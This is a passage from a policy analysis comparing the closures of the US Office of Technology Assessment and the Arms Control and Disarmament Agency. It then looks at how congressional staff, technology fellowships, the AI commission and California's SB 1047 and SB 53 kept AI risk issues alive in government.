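If a standing body sustains an issue, something should get worse when a government removes it. Two older American agencies that never reopened are a better test of this than the pandemic agencies, because BARDA survived and the White House office has already reopened. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), its in-house adviser on science and technology, in 1995. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) became part of the State Department on 1 April 1999. In Peters and Hogwood's terms, OTA's end was a termination, because its staff dispersed and nobody took over its work for years, while ACDA's was a succession, because the State Department took on its staff and duties.

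### How OTA chose and wrote its studies

In the 1960s, members of Congress complained that most of their expert advice on new technology came from the executive agencies that wanted money for it. In 1972, Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to tell them early about a technology's likely benefits and harms. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes how Congress designed the office to keep either party from controlling it. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set its policies and appointed its director, and the chair alternated between the two houses.

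Only a committee chair, the board, or the director (after consulting the board) could start a study. A chair could also do so on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of the committee, but an ordinary member of Congress could not order one.

For each study, OTA brought together experts and interested groups who disagreed with one another. Its analysts then set out the options and the arguments for and against each, without recommending one. The engineer Jon Peha later explained that this suited Congress because many members want an assessment they can trust but do not want anyone to tell them what to do. A recommendation would also have made OTA a party to the dispute.

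OTA needed most of a decade to earn that trust. By 1977 its first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), OTA recovered because the board stopped choosing staff and advisory panels and because John Gibbons, director from 1979, kept the office out of party fights. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and OTA refused.

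Over its lifetime OTA produced about 750 publications, from full assessments to workshop proceedings. In its last decade it had up to 143 permanent employees and many contractors. Its fiscal 1995 budget was $21.3 million ($33.4 million in 2019 prices), which members of Congress rounded up to $22 million in debate.

### Why the new majority cut it

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 and set out to shrink the federal government. On 27 July 1995, House and Senate negotiators agreed to disband OTA, as Sternberg reported in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*.

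The main argument for closing OTA was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, accepted that OTA had done good work but said that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, could do the same thing. Another Republican, Amo Houghton, proposed cutting 50 of OTA's 190 jobs and moving most of its analysts and money to the research service. A Senate committee objected that the two bodies worked so differently that a merger would damage the research service. Congress closed OTA without merging it.

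Critics also complained that OTA was slow. A full study could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said its reports often came well after Congress had decided. Some conservatives also thought OTA was biased, mainly because of the 1984 missile-defence paper, in which the physicist Ashton Carter doubted that President Reagan's planned shield would work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls that year but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the shield. Senator Jesse Helms, who later brought about the end of ACDA, called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted".

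How much the bias charge mattered in 1995 is unclear. Granger Morgan, a former OTA staff member, wrote at the time that the office was small and was overlooked in the rush to make cuts. He later told Duffany (2025), in *Bring back the OTA*, that the missile-defence work was part of the trouble. But OTA had Republican defenders, including Senator Charles Grassley, who had sat on its board since 1987.

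The Federation of American Scientists, which wants OTA back, gives a different explanation, that too few members had ever used it. The rules on requesting studies partly explain this. Democrats had controlled the House throughout OTA's existence, so no House Republican had ever chaired a committee that could order a study, and those who wanted one had to go through a Democratic chair or the board. Although OTA's design helped protect the balance of its studies, it left most House Republicans with little reason to miss the office when they took power in 1995.

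### The slow succession at the auditor

Congress soon wanted some of the work done again. In 2001 it told the auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment. GAO consulted 35 outside experts on identifying travellers by fingerprints, faces and other physical features, and published the result in November 2002. It produced only 16 assessments between then and 2019, when it set up a separate science and technology team. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the team grew from 49 people in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025.

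| | OTA in its last years | GAO's science and technology team |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of 1972, still in force | No law of its own |
| Who can start a study | Committee chairs, the board, or the director after consulting it | Congress or GAO itself |
| Oversight | 12 members of Congress, half from each party | Head of GAO |
| Money | Its own line in Congress's budget | A share of GAO's budget |
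| Staff | Up to 143 permanent posts, plus contractors | 175 projected for 2025 |
| Staff with doctorates | 58% | About 24% |
| Output | About 750 publications in 23 years | 32 assessments and 53 two-page briefings from 2019 to early 2025 |

The GAO team is now at least as large as OTA was, and in some ways easier to use. It answers short questions in as little as 24 hours, and GAO said in 2025 that it had responded to every congressional request on science and technology. The team also existed before public concern about AI peaked in 2023.

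GAO's work on AI has mostly concerned ordinary uses. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 technology assessments that GAO has published or begun since 2019. Eight have AI in the title and cover subjects such as medical diagnosis, drug development and the commercial development of generative AI. None of the titles refers to loss of human control over AI.

The team also depends on GAO's budget. GAO investigates whether the White House has illegally withheld money that Congress approved, which has made it a target. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting its budget by nearly half, and GAO's head warned that he would have to curtail its investment in science and technology. The Senate's version, which kept the budget flat at $811.9 million, became law. Roll Call's *GAO, Library of Congress avoid cuts in legislative branch bill* (2025) describes the dispute. In May 2026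 a House committee backed another bill to cut GAO's budget, this time by $200 million, or about a quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). Even GAO's own request for 2027 would reduce its total staff to 3,210, from 3,556 in 2025. Congress could therefore lose its technology analysts because of a dispute over withheld money, much as AI safety projects lost a funder when a cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt.

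### Thirty years of attempts to bring OTA back

Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen OTA by funding it and appointing a board. OTA's supporters have asked for this many times. *Another Physicist Congressman Attempts to Revive the Office of Technology Assessment* (Ambrose, 2016) describes a letter to the Speaker from 15 House members, two of them Republicans. Supporters came closest in 2019, when a House committee approved $6 million for OTA, as *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise* (Behrens, 2019) reported. The full House also approved the money, but the final law left it out. Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) asked for the same sum for fiscal 2026. Adjusted for inflation, $6 million in 2019 was less than a fifth of OTA's last full budget.

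A bill to relaunch OTA under a new name had 51 co-sponsors in the 2019–2020 Congress, 31 in the next, and 11 in the 2023–2024 Congress, when public concern about AI was at its first peak. At least in this case, a surge of attention did not help restore the institution.

Interest has recovered somewhat in 2026. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, reports that four Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced a new version of the bill to revive the office in late October, with about two months left to pass it. The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, which addresses the old complaint that it was too slow. But the bill provides no money, and the staff might be scientists on leave from other jobs for up to a year, who would bring current knowledge but leave before the office could build up much experience.

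The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), an advisory body that Congress created, would rather build on GAO. NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write the GAO team into law for ten years at $13.4 million a year, and the commission was seeking sponsors for the draft in July. The companion bill, NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create a science and technology adviser to Congress.

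### Whether Congress was worse informed

Congress lost a service when OTA closed. It had no technology assessments of its own between 1995 and 2002, and fewer than one a year for the next 17 years. Supporters of OTA often say that the closure left Congress ignorant as the internet arrived. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, and the drop in assessments does not show that Congress passed worse laws.

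After OTA closed in 1995, members of Congress briefly ordered more studies from the National Academies, the country's main independent scientific advisers, but their requests then fell back to the earlier level. Members may not have needed much technology assessment, or they may have found the Academies a poor substitute, because the Academies usually give Congress a consensus recommendation, while OTA gave it a set of choices.

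The best outside assessment came in 2019, when the National Academy of Public Administration, at Congress's request, reviewed the scientific help available to its members. It found gaps in four of six kinds of support, though GAO's summary labels three of those gaps modest. The reviewers did not consider reviving OTA, because Congress had been building up GAO for years. They assessed the services on offer but did not measure what members knew or how they voted.

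Another difficulty is that Congress made other cuts when it closed OTA. *Recommendations to Strengthen GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Program* (Graves and Lips, 2021) points out that committees, members' offices and other support agencies also lost staff at that time. Since 1989, committees have lost over 1,000 posts and support agencies more than 2,500, which together is many times OTA's size. If Congress did become worse at judging technology, those losses could account for most of the decline.

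Those who think other sources suffice can point to GAO. Tim Persons, then its chief scientist, argued in *Congressional science and technology capacity is stronger than you think* (The Hill) that critics' view was outdated because GAO had hired more than 140 people for its science and technology team since 2019. GAO now says it has substantially closed the gaps found in 2019. GAO was judging its own work, and some of the members of Congress it serves disagreed. In 2023 four House Democrats, who were also the main sponsors of the effort to revive OTA, asked for a review of the gaps that remained in GAO's support, according to *Reps. Takano, Casten, Foster, Beyer Emphasize Need for Broader Technical Competence* (2023), from Rep. Mark Takano's office.

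Closing OTA destroyed a body of expertise that Congress took more than twenty years to replace, and the replacement only partly resembled OTA. Universities, the Academies and congressional fellows (scientists who spend a year or so in a member's office) made up for some of the loss. Nobody seems to have traced a particular bad law to OTA's absence.

### An agency with its own line to the president

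ACDA existed to argue for arms control inside the executive branch, whereas OTA informed Congress without taking sides. President Kennedy and Congress created ACDA in September 1961. The bill's main advocate, John McCloy, told senators in effect that arms control was too important to be "buried in the State Department".

Thomas Graham, for many years ACDA's general counsel, told a Senate subcommittee that the State Department's main task is to keep good relations with other countries, and that arms control often gets in the way of that (Graham 2008, *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process*). Pressing Pakistan about its nuclear programme, for example, annoys Pakistan, so the diplomats responsible for relations with Pakistan will usually oppose it, and inside the department they will usually win. ACDA's director could take such a disagreement straight to the president.

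This was an independent voice, meaning the right to advise the decision-maker without the consent of a department with other priorities. Without it, a government can have excellent specialists whose superiors don't pass on their advice, and a subject can be on the official agenda when nobody in the room is free to argue for restraint.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the strongest example of what the right could achieve. In the 1960s the State Department wanted the NATO allies to share a nuclear force, which was hard to reconcile with a treaty against spreading nuclear weapons. ACDA pressed for the treaty almost alone within the government and led the American side of the talks. Graham thinks the treaty might never have existed without an independent ACDA. He is not a neutral source, but the Arms Control Association's *Not with a bang but a whimper*, a comment on the agency's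 closure, also says that ACDA's persistence allowed President Johnson to complete the treaty over the objections of major allies.

The right mattered much less when the president did not want to listen. After SALT I came under attack in the Senate, the Nixon White House cut ACDA's budget by 30% in 1973 and reduced its role to research and staff support. Under Reagan, its directors were as often opponents of arms control as advocates. Under the first President Bush, Secretary of State James Baker and a few senior officials made considerable progress on arms control with the Soviet Union with little involvement from ACDA. So having the agency did not guarantee progress, and progress did not always depend on it.

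### How ACDA lost its independence

By the end of the Cold War the agency had been in decline for over a decade. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1992) found that the president's most influential advisers on arms control, and most of the ambassadors who negotiated it, now worked for the State Department. Experienced staff had left for other agencies, and ACDA struggled to fill its top jobs. It no longer had more expertise than its rivals, except in a few areas such as chemical weapons.

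The best argument for abolition was that specialists worked all over the executive branch, so a separate agency of roughly 250 people looked like a duplicate, and merging it would put arms control inside a more powerful department. Secretaries of State Warren Christopher and Madeleine Albright both wanted the merger, and the Clinton administration could present it as part of its programme to streamline government. The Stimson Center saw the same spread of specialists as a reason to keep ACDA, because the other departments had a poor record on non-proliferation and on carrying out treaties. It also doubted that the Chemical Weapons Convention, the global ban on those weapons, would have been ready to sign in January 1993 without ACDA's technical knowledge and institutional memory.

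In 1993 the State Department proposed to take over ACDA, and other departments either supported the agency or stayed neutral. But after the 1994 election, Jesse Helms became chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and tried to merge three independent foreign policy agencies, including ACDA, into the State Department. ACDA's director, John Holum, held off the merger in 1995 with the president's help.

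Helms then gained leverage over the Chemical Weapons Convention, which ACDA had done much to negotiate. The United States had to ratify it by early 1997 to have full influence over its inspection rules, and Helms's committee could delay the vote. In December 1996 the White House told Holum that ACDA's independence had to end. By early 1997 all four of its assistant directors had left, and nobody expected Helms to let replacements through. ACDA's leaders decided to negotiate the best terms they could, and finished on 18 April 1997. The Senate approved the convention six days later, and ACDA's independence was one of the concessions made to get that approval.

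The terms were meant to preserve the agency's voice inside the department. A new under secretary of state for arms control would attend all National Security Council meetings on the subject. The under secretary could also write to the president through the secretary of state, who could add comments but had to pass the message on. Clinton put the right to attend the meetings into a presidential directive in June 1998.

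### After the merger

Holum had helped design these terms, had "high hopes" for them, and became the first under secretary. Fourteen years after the merger, he concluded in *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again* that it had failed. Graham had reached the same view in 2008. Both men had spent years at ACDA and regretted its loss, but Holum's judgement deserves somewhat more weight because he was admitting that his own plan had not worked.

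The arrangement was in place for only about twenty months under the president who had agreed to it. In 2001 George W. Bush appointed John Bolton, who would dissolve the White House's global health security office seventeen years later, as under secretary. According to Holum, Bolton disdained formal arms control and neglected the offices that worked on it. In 2004 the department's inspector general reported that authority was unclear and that the offices competed with one another. In 2005 the department announced that it would merge the arms control and non-proliferation bureaus, and the merger eliminated senior posts. A 2009 GAO review, which Holum cites, found that senior managers had planned the change with little or no advice from the people who did the work.

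Specialists then began to leave, and Holum blames retirements, departures out of frustration and slow hiring for the loss. The State Department gave more of its senior posts to career diplomats, who change jobs every few years, and treated scientists as support staff who write briefing notes. A 2013 study at Harvard's Belfer Center, on which Holum draws, called this "crowding out" and warned that the department was losing its institutional memory. Neither Holum nor Graham says how many specialists were lost, so the size of the loss is uncertain. In 2025 the department reorganised again and combined its remaining arms control and non-proliferation work in a single bureau, moving further from the separate bureaus promised in 1997.

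The clearest example of what was lost without an independent arms control agency is the agreement of 2005 to 2007 on nuclear cooperation with India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Specialists in the State Department warned that an exception for a friendly country would make the treaty harder to enforce against others. The department wanted better relations with India and overruled them, and they had no separate route to the president. Kennedy's advisers had foreseen exactly this conflict. Holum concedes that the deal would almost certainly have gone through even with an independent agency, but he thinks such an agency might have won conditions, such as an Indian promise to give up nuclear weapons eventually.

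### The closure and the end of the Cold War

American arms control shrank after 1999, but several things besides the merger could explain that. With the Soviet Union gone, Congress paid less attention to nuclear danger, and Graham lists this among the reasons Congress stopped defending ACDA. So the end of the Cold War helped cause both the closure and the weaker policy that followed.

The years from 1991 to 1999, when the Cold War was over but ACDA was still independent, help separate the two. In 1993 the United States extended its pause in nuclear testing, which ACDA had long been alone in advocating. The agency then led the diplomacy that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in 1995 and the negotiation of a complete test ban in 1996. ACDA clearly still had useful work after the Cold War, and its decline had begun in the late 1970s, well before the Cold War ended.

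The effects of the merger are much harder to separate from those of the change of president in 2001. Graham lists the setbacks of the following years, including withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the end of American efforts to ratify the test ban. But Bush's administration opposed those agreements, and it could have appointed an ACDA director who agreed with it, as Reagan had. New START, which the Obama administration negotiated in 2010 without an independent agency, is the best evidence that the closure did not end arms control. The closure did remove a source of resistance in cases like the India deal, where the president might have been open to persuasion on the details.

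### What absorption keeps and what it loses

On the day of the merger, ACDA's people, files and legal duties all moved to the State Department, whereas OTA's people scattered. Absorption therefore kept expertise far better than abolition at first, but the advantage shrank with time. Holum argues that gifted specialists leave, or never come, if they cannot lead negotiations or get a hearing. If he is right, an absorbed agency first loses influence and then, as a result, some of its expertise. Keeping the files does not make up for losing the specialists. The Federation of American Scientists and Princeton University still keep OTA's archive, and anyone can read it, but it does not cover technologies invented since the agency closed.

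Neither agency did much to revive public attention, which was never its job. ACDA could add to the official agenda by proposing a treaty that the rest of the government did not want, while OTA studied questions that committees had already decided to ask. Only ACDA contributed directly to protective action, by helping to negotiate limits that bound the United States and other countries.

The two cases also suggest that an agency can recover more easily from cuts than from closure. Graham observed that a president could neglect an independent ACDA and a later director could still rebuild it, as Fred Iklé did in the mid-1970s after Nixon's cuts. The agency Iklé inherited was weakened, but it still had employees, a budget and a role in policy discussions. Once ACDA had been absorbed into a department, little remained to rebuild. OTA's founding law is still in force, but the office has had no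 staff since 1996 and Congress has never funded it again.

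## Legislative staff, technology fellows and policy entrepreneurs

An issue with no office of its own can survive in a legislature if someone there keeps working on it. After the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed, members of Congress who wanted advice on technology turned to a few aides, scientists paid by outside groups, and campaigners. These people cost far less than an agency, but they can leave at any time, and no one has to replace them.

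### Solutions kept ready

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneur" for someone who spends time, energy, reputation and sometimes money on a proposal in the hope of a later return. Policy entrepreneurs may hold elected or appointed office, or work for an interest group or a research organisation.

Kingdon argued that the problems that get attention, the proposals that specialists work on, and the political mood develop separately. He doubted that politicians usually notice a problem, then look for a solution, then adopt it. A law becomes possible when all three come together in what he called a policy window, which soon closes. Drafting a workable proposal takes longer than the window stays open, so someone must have written it beforehand. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes Kingdon's description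 of successful entrepreneurs, who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

If Kingdon is right, much of the useful work on an issue happens in its quiet years. But having a draft ready doesn't guarantee success. OTA's supporters have had one for thirty years and still haven't succeeded.

The people who keep an issue alive in a legislature have different powers and limits. An elected sponsor can introduce a bill and bring it back after a defeat, but has to win elections and deal with many other subjects. A permanent committee aide cannot introduce a bill, but drafts the text and learns which clauses particular members will accept. A visiting fellow brings technical knowledge for a year or two and is paid by another organization. An outside advocate can stay with one issue for as long as funding lasts, but can only try to persuade.

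### How much experience Congress keeps

The House of Representatives has about as many staff as it had in the 1970s, but fewer of them are specialists. Congressional Research Service estimates, reported by Roll Call and quoted in a Claremont McKenna College post, put the total at 8,831 in 1977 and 9,247 in 2023. Committees, which employ most of the subject experts, went from more than 2,000 staff in 1978 to 1,170 in 2023. In both the House and the Senate, members' personal offices gained staff as committees lost them.

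Most aides do not stay long. An older survey in the *Congressional Capacity Brief* found an average tenure of 3.1 years. About a third of legislative staff had not served a full two-year Congress, and 43% planned to leave before the current one ended. An aide who arrived at the 2023 peak of concern about AI and stayed for the average time would have left before concern reached a new high in September 2026.

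Pay is one reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024* puts median pay, in 2025 prices, at $78,605 for a House legislative assistant and $120,715 for a legislative director, who runs an office's policy work. Roll Call (2026) reports that fewer aides now earn less than a living wage, but that many people still worry about a brain drain. House budgets have been flat since 2023. Nehls, in *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, finds that staff numbers began to fall again in 2025 and that offices are hiring more interns while permanent entry-level jobs disappear.

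Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues (2018), in *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*, tested whether House members with more experienced staff are more effective lawmakers. For each member between 1997 and 2013, they added up the years that the member's legislative aides had worked in Congress. They compared this total with a score for how far the member's own bills got. The score gives more weight to important bills and averages 1 across the House. Their main models compare each member with the same member in other years, so a lifelong enthusiasm for lawmaking cannot explain the results.

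Five more years of combined staff experience was associated with a rise of 0.03 points in the average member's score, too small to distinguish from zero. For a committee chair, the same five years was associated with a rise of about 0.67 points, or 14% of chairs' average score of 4.66. One point is roughly equal to getting one more major bill into law.

The experience of an office's longest-serving aide mattered more than the staff's total experience. When that aide had five more years in Congress, the member's score was about 17% higher (95% confidence interval: 5% to 29%), and for chairs it was 36% higher. Neither a larger legislative staff nor a more expensive one had a detectable effect. In 2013 and 2014, fewer than a quarter of members employed a legislative aide with ten years' experience.

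Crosson and colleagues' method does not quite rule out the possibility that keen legislators simply keep better aides, although they think it does. A member may hire a veteran aide in the same year that a big bill is coming. Their finding that first-term members gain about 11% from five more years of staff experience rests on even weaker evidence, because it comes from comparing different members.

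A 1995 rule change gives better evidence that staff affect how effective lawmakers are. The House stopped groups of members from using its funds to pay for shared staff, so the leaders of those groups suddenly lost aides through no choice of their own. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* reports that these leaders then became less effective on several measures, even after adjusting for party and position.

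These studies measure whether bills advance, not whether the bills are good policy or whether an issue stays on the agenda through a decade of little public attention. Still, they suggest that a risk issue would gain more from one experienced staffer who works for the chair of the relevant committee than from several clever new staffers.

### Three fellowship programmes

Outside groups have tried to fill the gap with fellowships. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs the oldest. In 2015, Travis Moore, a former congressional aide, founded TechCongress, a non-profit that places technologists only in Congress. The Horizon Institute for Public Service began in 2022 with nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy.

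The table draws on AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026), TechCongress's *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) and a Horizon Institute for Public Service job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026).

| | AAAS | TechCongress | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fellows | 1973 | 2016 | 2022 |
| Where they work | Mostly federal agencies | Congress | Congress, agencies and think tanks |
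| Recent class | 148 in 2025–26, of whom 38 in Congress | 15 in January 2026 | 35 in 2026 |
| Total so far | Over 4,000 alumni | Nearly 140 | Over 80 before the 2026 class |
| Main sources of money | Federal government, foundations, scientific societies | Foundations | Open Philanthropy at first, later other donors too |

Horizon's fellows first take about three months of part-time training in how the government works and how to write for policymakers. They then choose which offices to approach, and the offices decide whether to make an offer. Horizon pays their salaries, and the host office directs their work.

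Fellows can be placed quickly. Wagstaff (2026), a machine-learning researcher who had taught at Oregon State University, interviewed with AAAS on 15 August 2023, received an offer three days later and flew to Washington on 30 August. She then spent a year as AI adviser to Senator Mark Kelly. Agencies don't hire that fast, but a one-year placement ends at about the time a fellow has learned how a Senate office works.

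A fellowship keeps expertise in government only if its fellows stay on afterwards. By the end of 2025, 35 of the 130 people TechCongress had placed (27%) had gone on to permanent jobs as congressional staff. Some now hold posts where they could influence policy for years. Rahul Hebbar, for example, joined the House Foreign Affairs Committee to work on export controls for new technology. Moore said in 2023 that two thirds of fellows wanted to stay but just under a third could, so the main obstacle seems to be a shortage of jobs.

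Horizon says over 90% of its alumni go on to full-time roles in policy or government, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). That figure includes think tank jobs, so it does not show that Horizon's alumni stay in Congress more often.

Horizon's pay may make jobs in Congress look less attractive. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that most fellows earned $105,000. He did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. The 2027 rate is $130,000, more than the median legislative director earns. A fellow who then became a House legislative assistant on median pay would take a pay cut of about 40%.

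### The 2023 dispute over who paid

Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding, through Horizon, the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's main partners on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require licences for advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

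Critics feared that the fellows, and the think tanks that Open Philanthropy also funded, would focus Congress on the risk of human extinction and away from present harms such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, added that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies with financial ties to Open Philanthropy's main donor. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, pointed out that Congress spends very little time on technology. If it takes up AI only once, whoever sets the priorities then gains a great deal. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowship arrangement a conflict of interest.

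Zwetsloot replied that Horizon takes no policy positions, does not send fellows to particular offices and does not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows, and that licensing would burden the largest companies most. The offices said senators made their own decisions. A fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked mostly on a law about semiconductors and research.

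An August 2022 Open Philanthropy page about the fellowship weakens Horizon's reply. In it, Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The wording was no longer on Horizon's website by the time Politico looked.

Politico showed that the fellows had access, but not that they changed what Congress did. The later record suggests that any effect was small. In May 2024 Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published a joint AI plan that discussed catastrophic risk, but their most prominent request was for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research. Blumenthal's licensing plan did not become law in that Congress. According to a later news report quoted in the forum post *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a campaign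 led by IBM and Meta had already caused key lawmakers to tone down their warnings. Representative Ted Lieu had said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out, but a year later he was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on it. Fellows could still have influenced which questions senators asked, which would leave little trace in the laws they passed.

Technology companies were funding fellows too. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the funding for a new group of six AAAS fellows on AI. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, suggested the group over dinner in July, and the fellows were at work by October. AAAS said the companies had no say in who was chosen or where they went. Heinrich and Rounds, whose offices were at the centre of the first story, each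 took one of these fellows as well as one from Horizon, so both had advisers with different backers.

TechCongress, which had stopped taking corporate money, drew the opposite lesson from the same facts, with Moore arguing that aides who understand technology are better able to resist lobbyists. He had founded it because, as an aide trying to understand a cybersecurity bill, he could find nobody in Congress to ask and had to go to a large technology company. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, worried more that the placements were too short for Congress to build lasting knowledge.

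The complaint later came from the right as well. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It noted that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow before he introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Nobody has shown that the fellow was involved in the bill, and Congress left the measure out of that year's final defence act.

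### A commission that wrote its own clauses

In August 2018, when few voters thought about AI, Congress used its annual defence act to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the fifteen-member commission. Its members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, as well as Jason Matheny, who was then setting up the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy paid for.

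Congress passes a defence act every year, so the commission's staff did not need to wait for a crisis. They sent recommendations to the armed services committees in time for the next act. The act that became law in January 2021 made the Pentagon's AI centre report more directly to the department's leaders, as the commission had urged. It also set up a task force to plan shared computing power for researchers, whose work led to a pilot scheme in 2024. The commission's final report, published in March 2021, included draft legislation that congressional aides could copy into bills.

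The commission closed in October 2021. Its executive director, Yll Bajraktari, and several colleagues moved to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a new non-profit that Schmidt funded, and kept promoting the same ideas. The $32 billion in the senators' 2024 plan was the target the commission had set three years earlier. Congress also copied the commission's form when it created a similar body on biotechnology in December 2021. Young serves on that commission, and his Horizon fellow spent much of 2023 helping him with its work.

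This is a good record for a temporary body in a quiet period. It preserved expertise and put AI on the official agenda two years before ChatGPT. But it focused mainly on competition with China, and only a small part of its work concerned loss of human control over advanced AI. It asked for better testing of military AI and for a public promise that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. That promise became American policy in 2022. Some of its larger proposals were never carried out, including a new university to train technologists for government. After 2021, Schmidt's money did more than any public institution to keep the group together.

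### From veto to law in California

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth organisation Encode, and Economic Security California Action. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

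The veto came during the dip in public concern about AI risk. Yet exactly a year later, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care, and write and follow a safety plan | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside check | Yearly independent audit | Reports of serious incidents to the state |
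| Staff who report dangers | Protected | Protected |
| Largest penalty | A share of the model's training cost | $1 million per violation |

Mostly the same people worked on SB 1047 and SB 53. Wiener wrote both bills, and Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, moved to Encode. Thomas Woodside, who had also worked on SB 1047, co-founded the Secure AI Project, which became the third sponsor of SB 53. They therefore knew which clauses had led the governor to veto the first bill.

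Newsom gave them an opening on the day of the veto by asking a group of academics to advise him on rules for advanced AI. In their final report in June 2025, the academics favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener already had a bill before the legislature on whistleblowers and public computing, and within about three weeks of the report he had added the group's other main ideas to it. Anthropic endorsed the amended bill in September.

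This is the clearest case in AI policy of individuals sustaining an issue through a dip in attention until a protective law passed, although the dip was short and the law is much weaker than they first wanted. Someone else might have acted on the academics' report, since New York enacted a similar law in December 2025 with different sponsors. But California's law would probably have taken longer, because a new sponsor would have had to draft the text and find allies.

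The effort also depended heavily on one legislator, Wiener. He entered the state Senate in 2016, and California limits legislators to twelve years, so someone else will have to defend and update the law in the legislature after 2028 at the latest.

### The money on the other side

The law's opponents can also ask Congress to override it. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported in June that an industry non-profit had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet companies that want Congress to override state AI rules. The aides included staff of the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) describes similar visits to San Francisco, Los Angeles and London, paid for by a group whose members include many AI lobbyists.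 For an aide with two years' experience and no specialist colleague to consult, such a trip may be the most detailed briefing on AI available.

The AI industry has far more money to spend on politics than the fellowships do. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation. Meta alone spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, on all subjects. Leading the Future, an election fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million that year to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safety rules.

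Companies will probably also keep their lobbyists when the public loses interest, as Edelman argued regulated industries do. But a fellow's place in a Senate office ends when the grant does, unless the senator can find money for a salary.

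## Government AI institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States each launched an office for testing advanced AI around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Both were meant to last, but neither has a law of its own. Three years later, the directors of the UK institute were advising the prime minister about loss of human control over AI, while the US institute had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Since their legal positions are so similar, the difference must come mostly from factors such as money, leadership, freedom to publish and the people who would defend them.

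### How the institutes began and what they do

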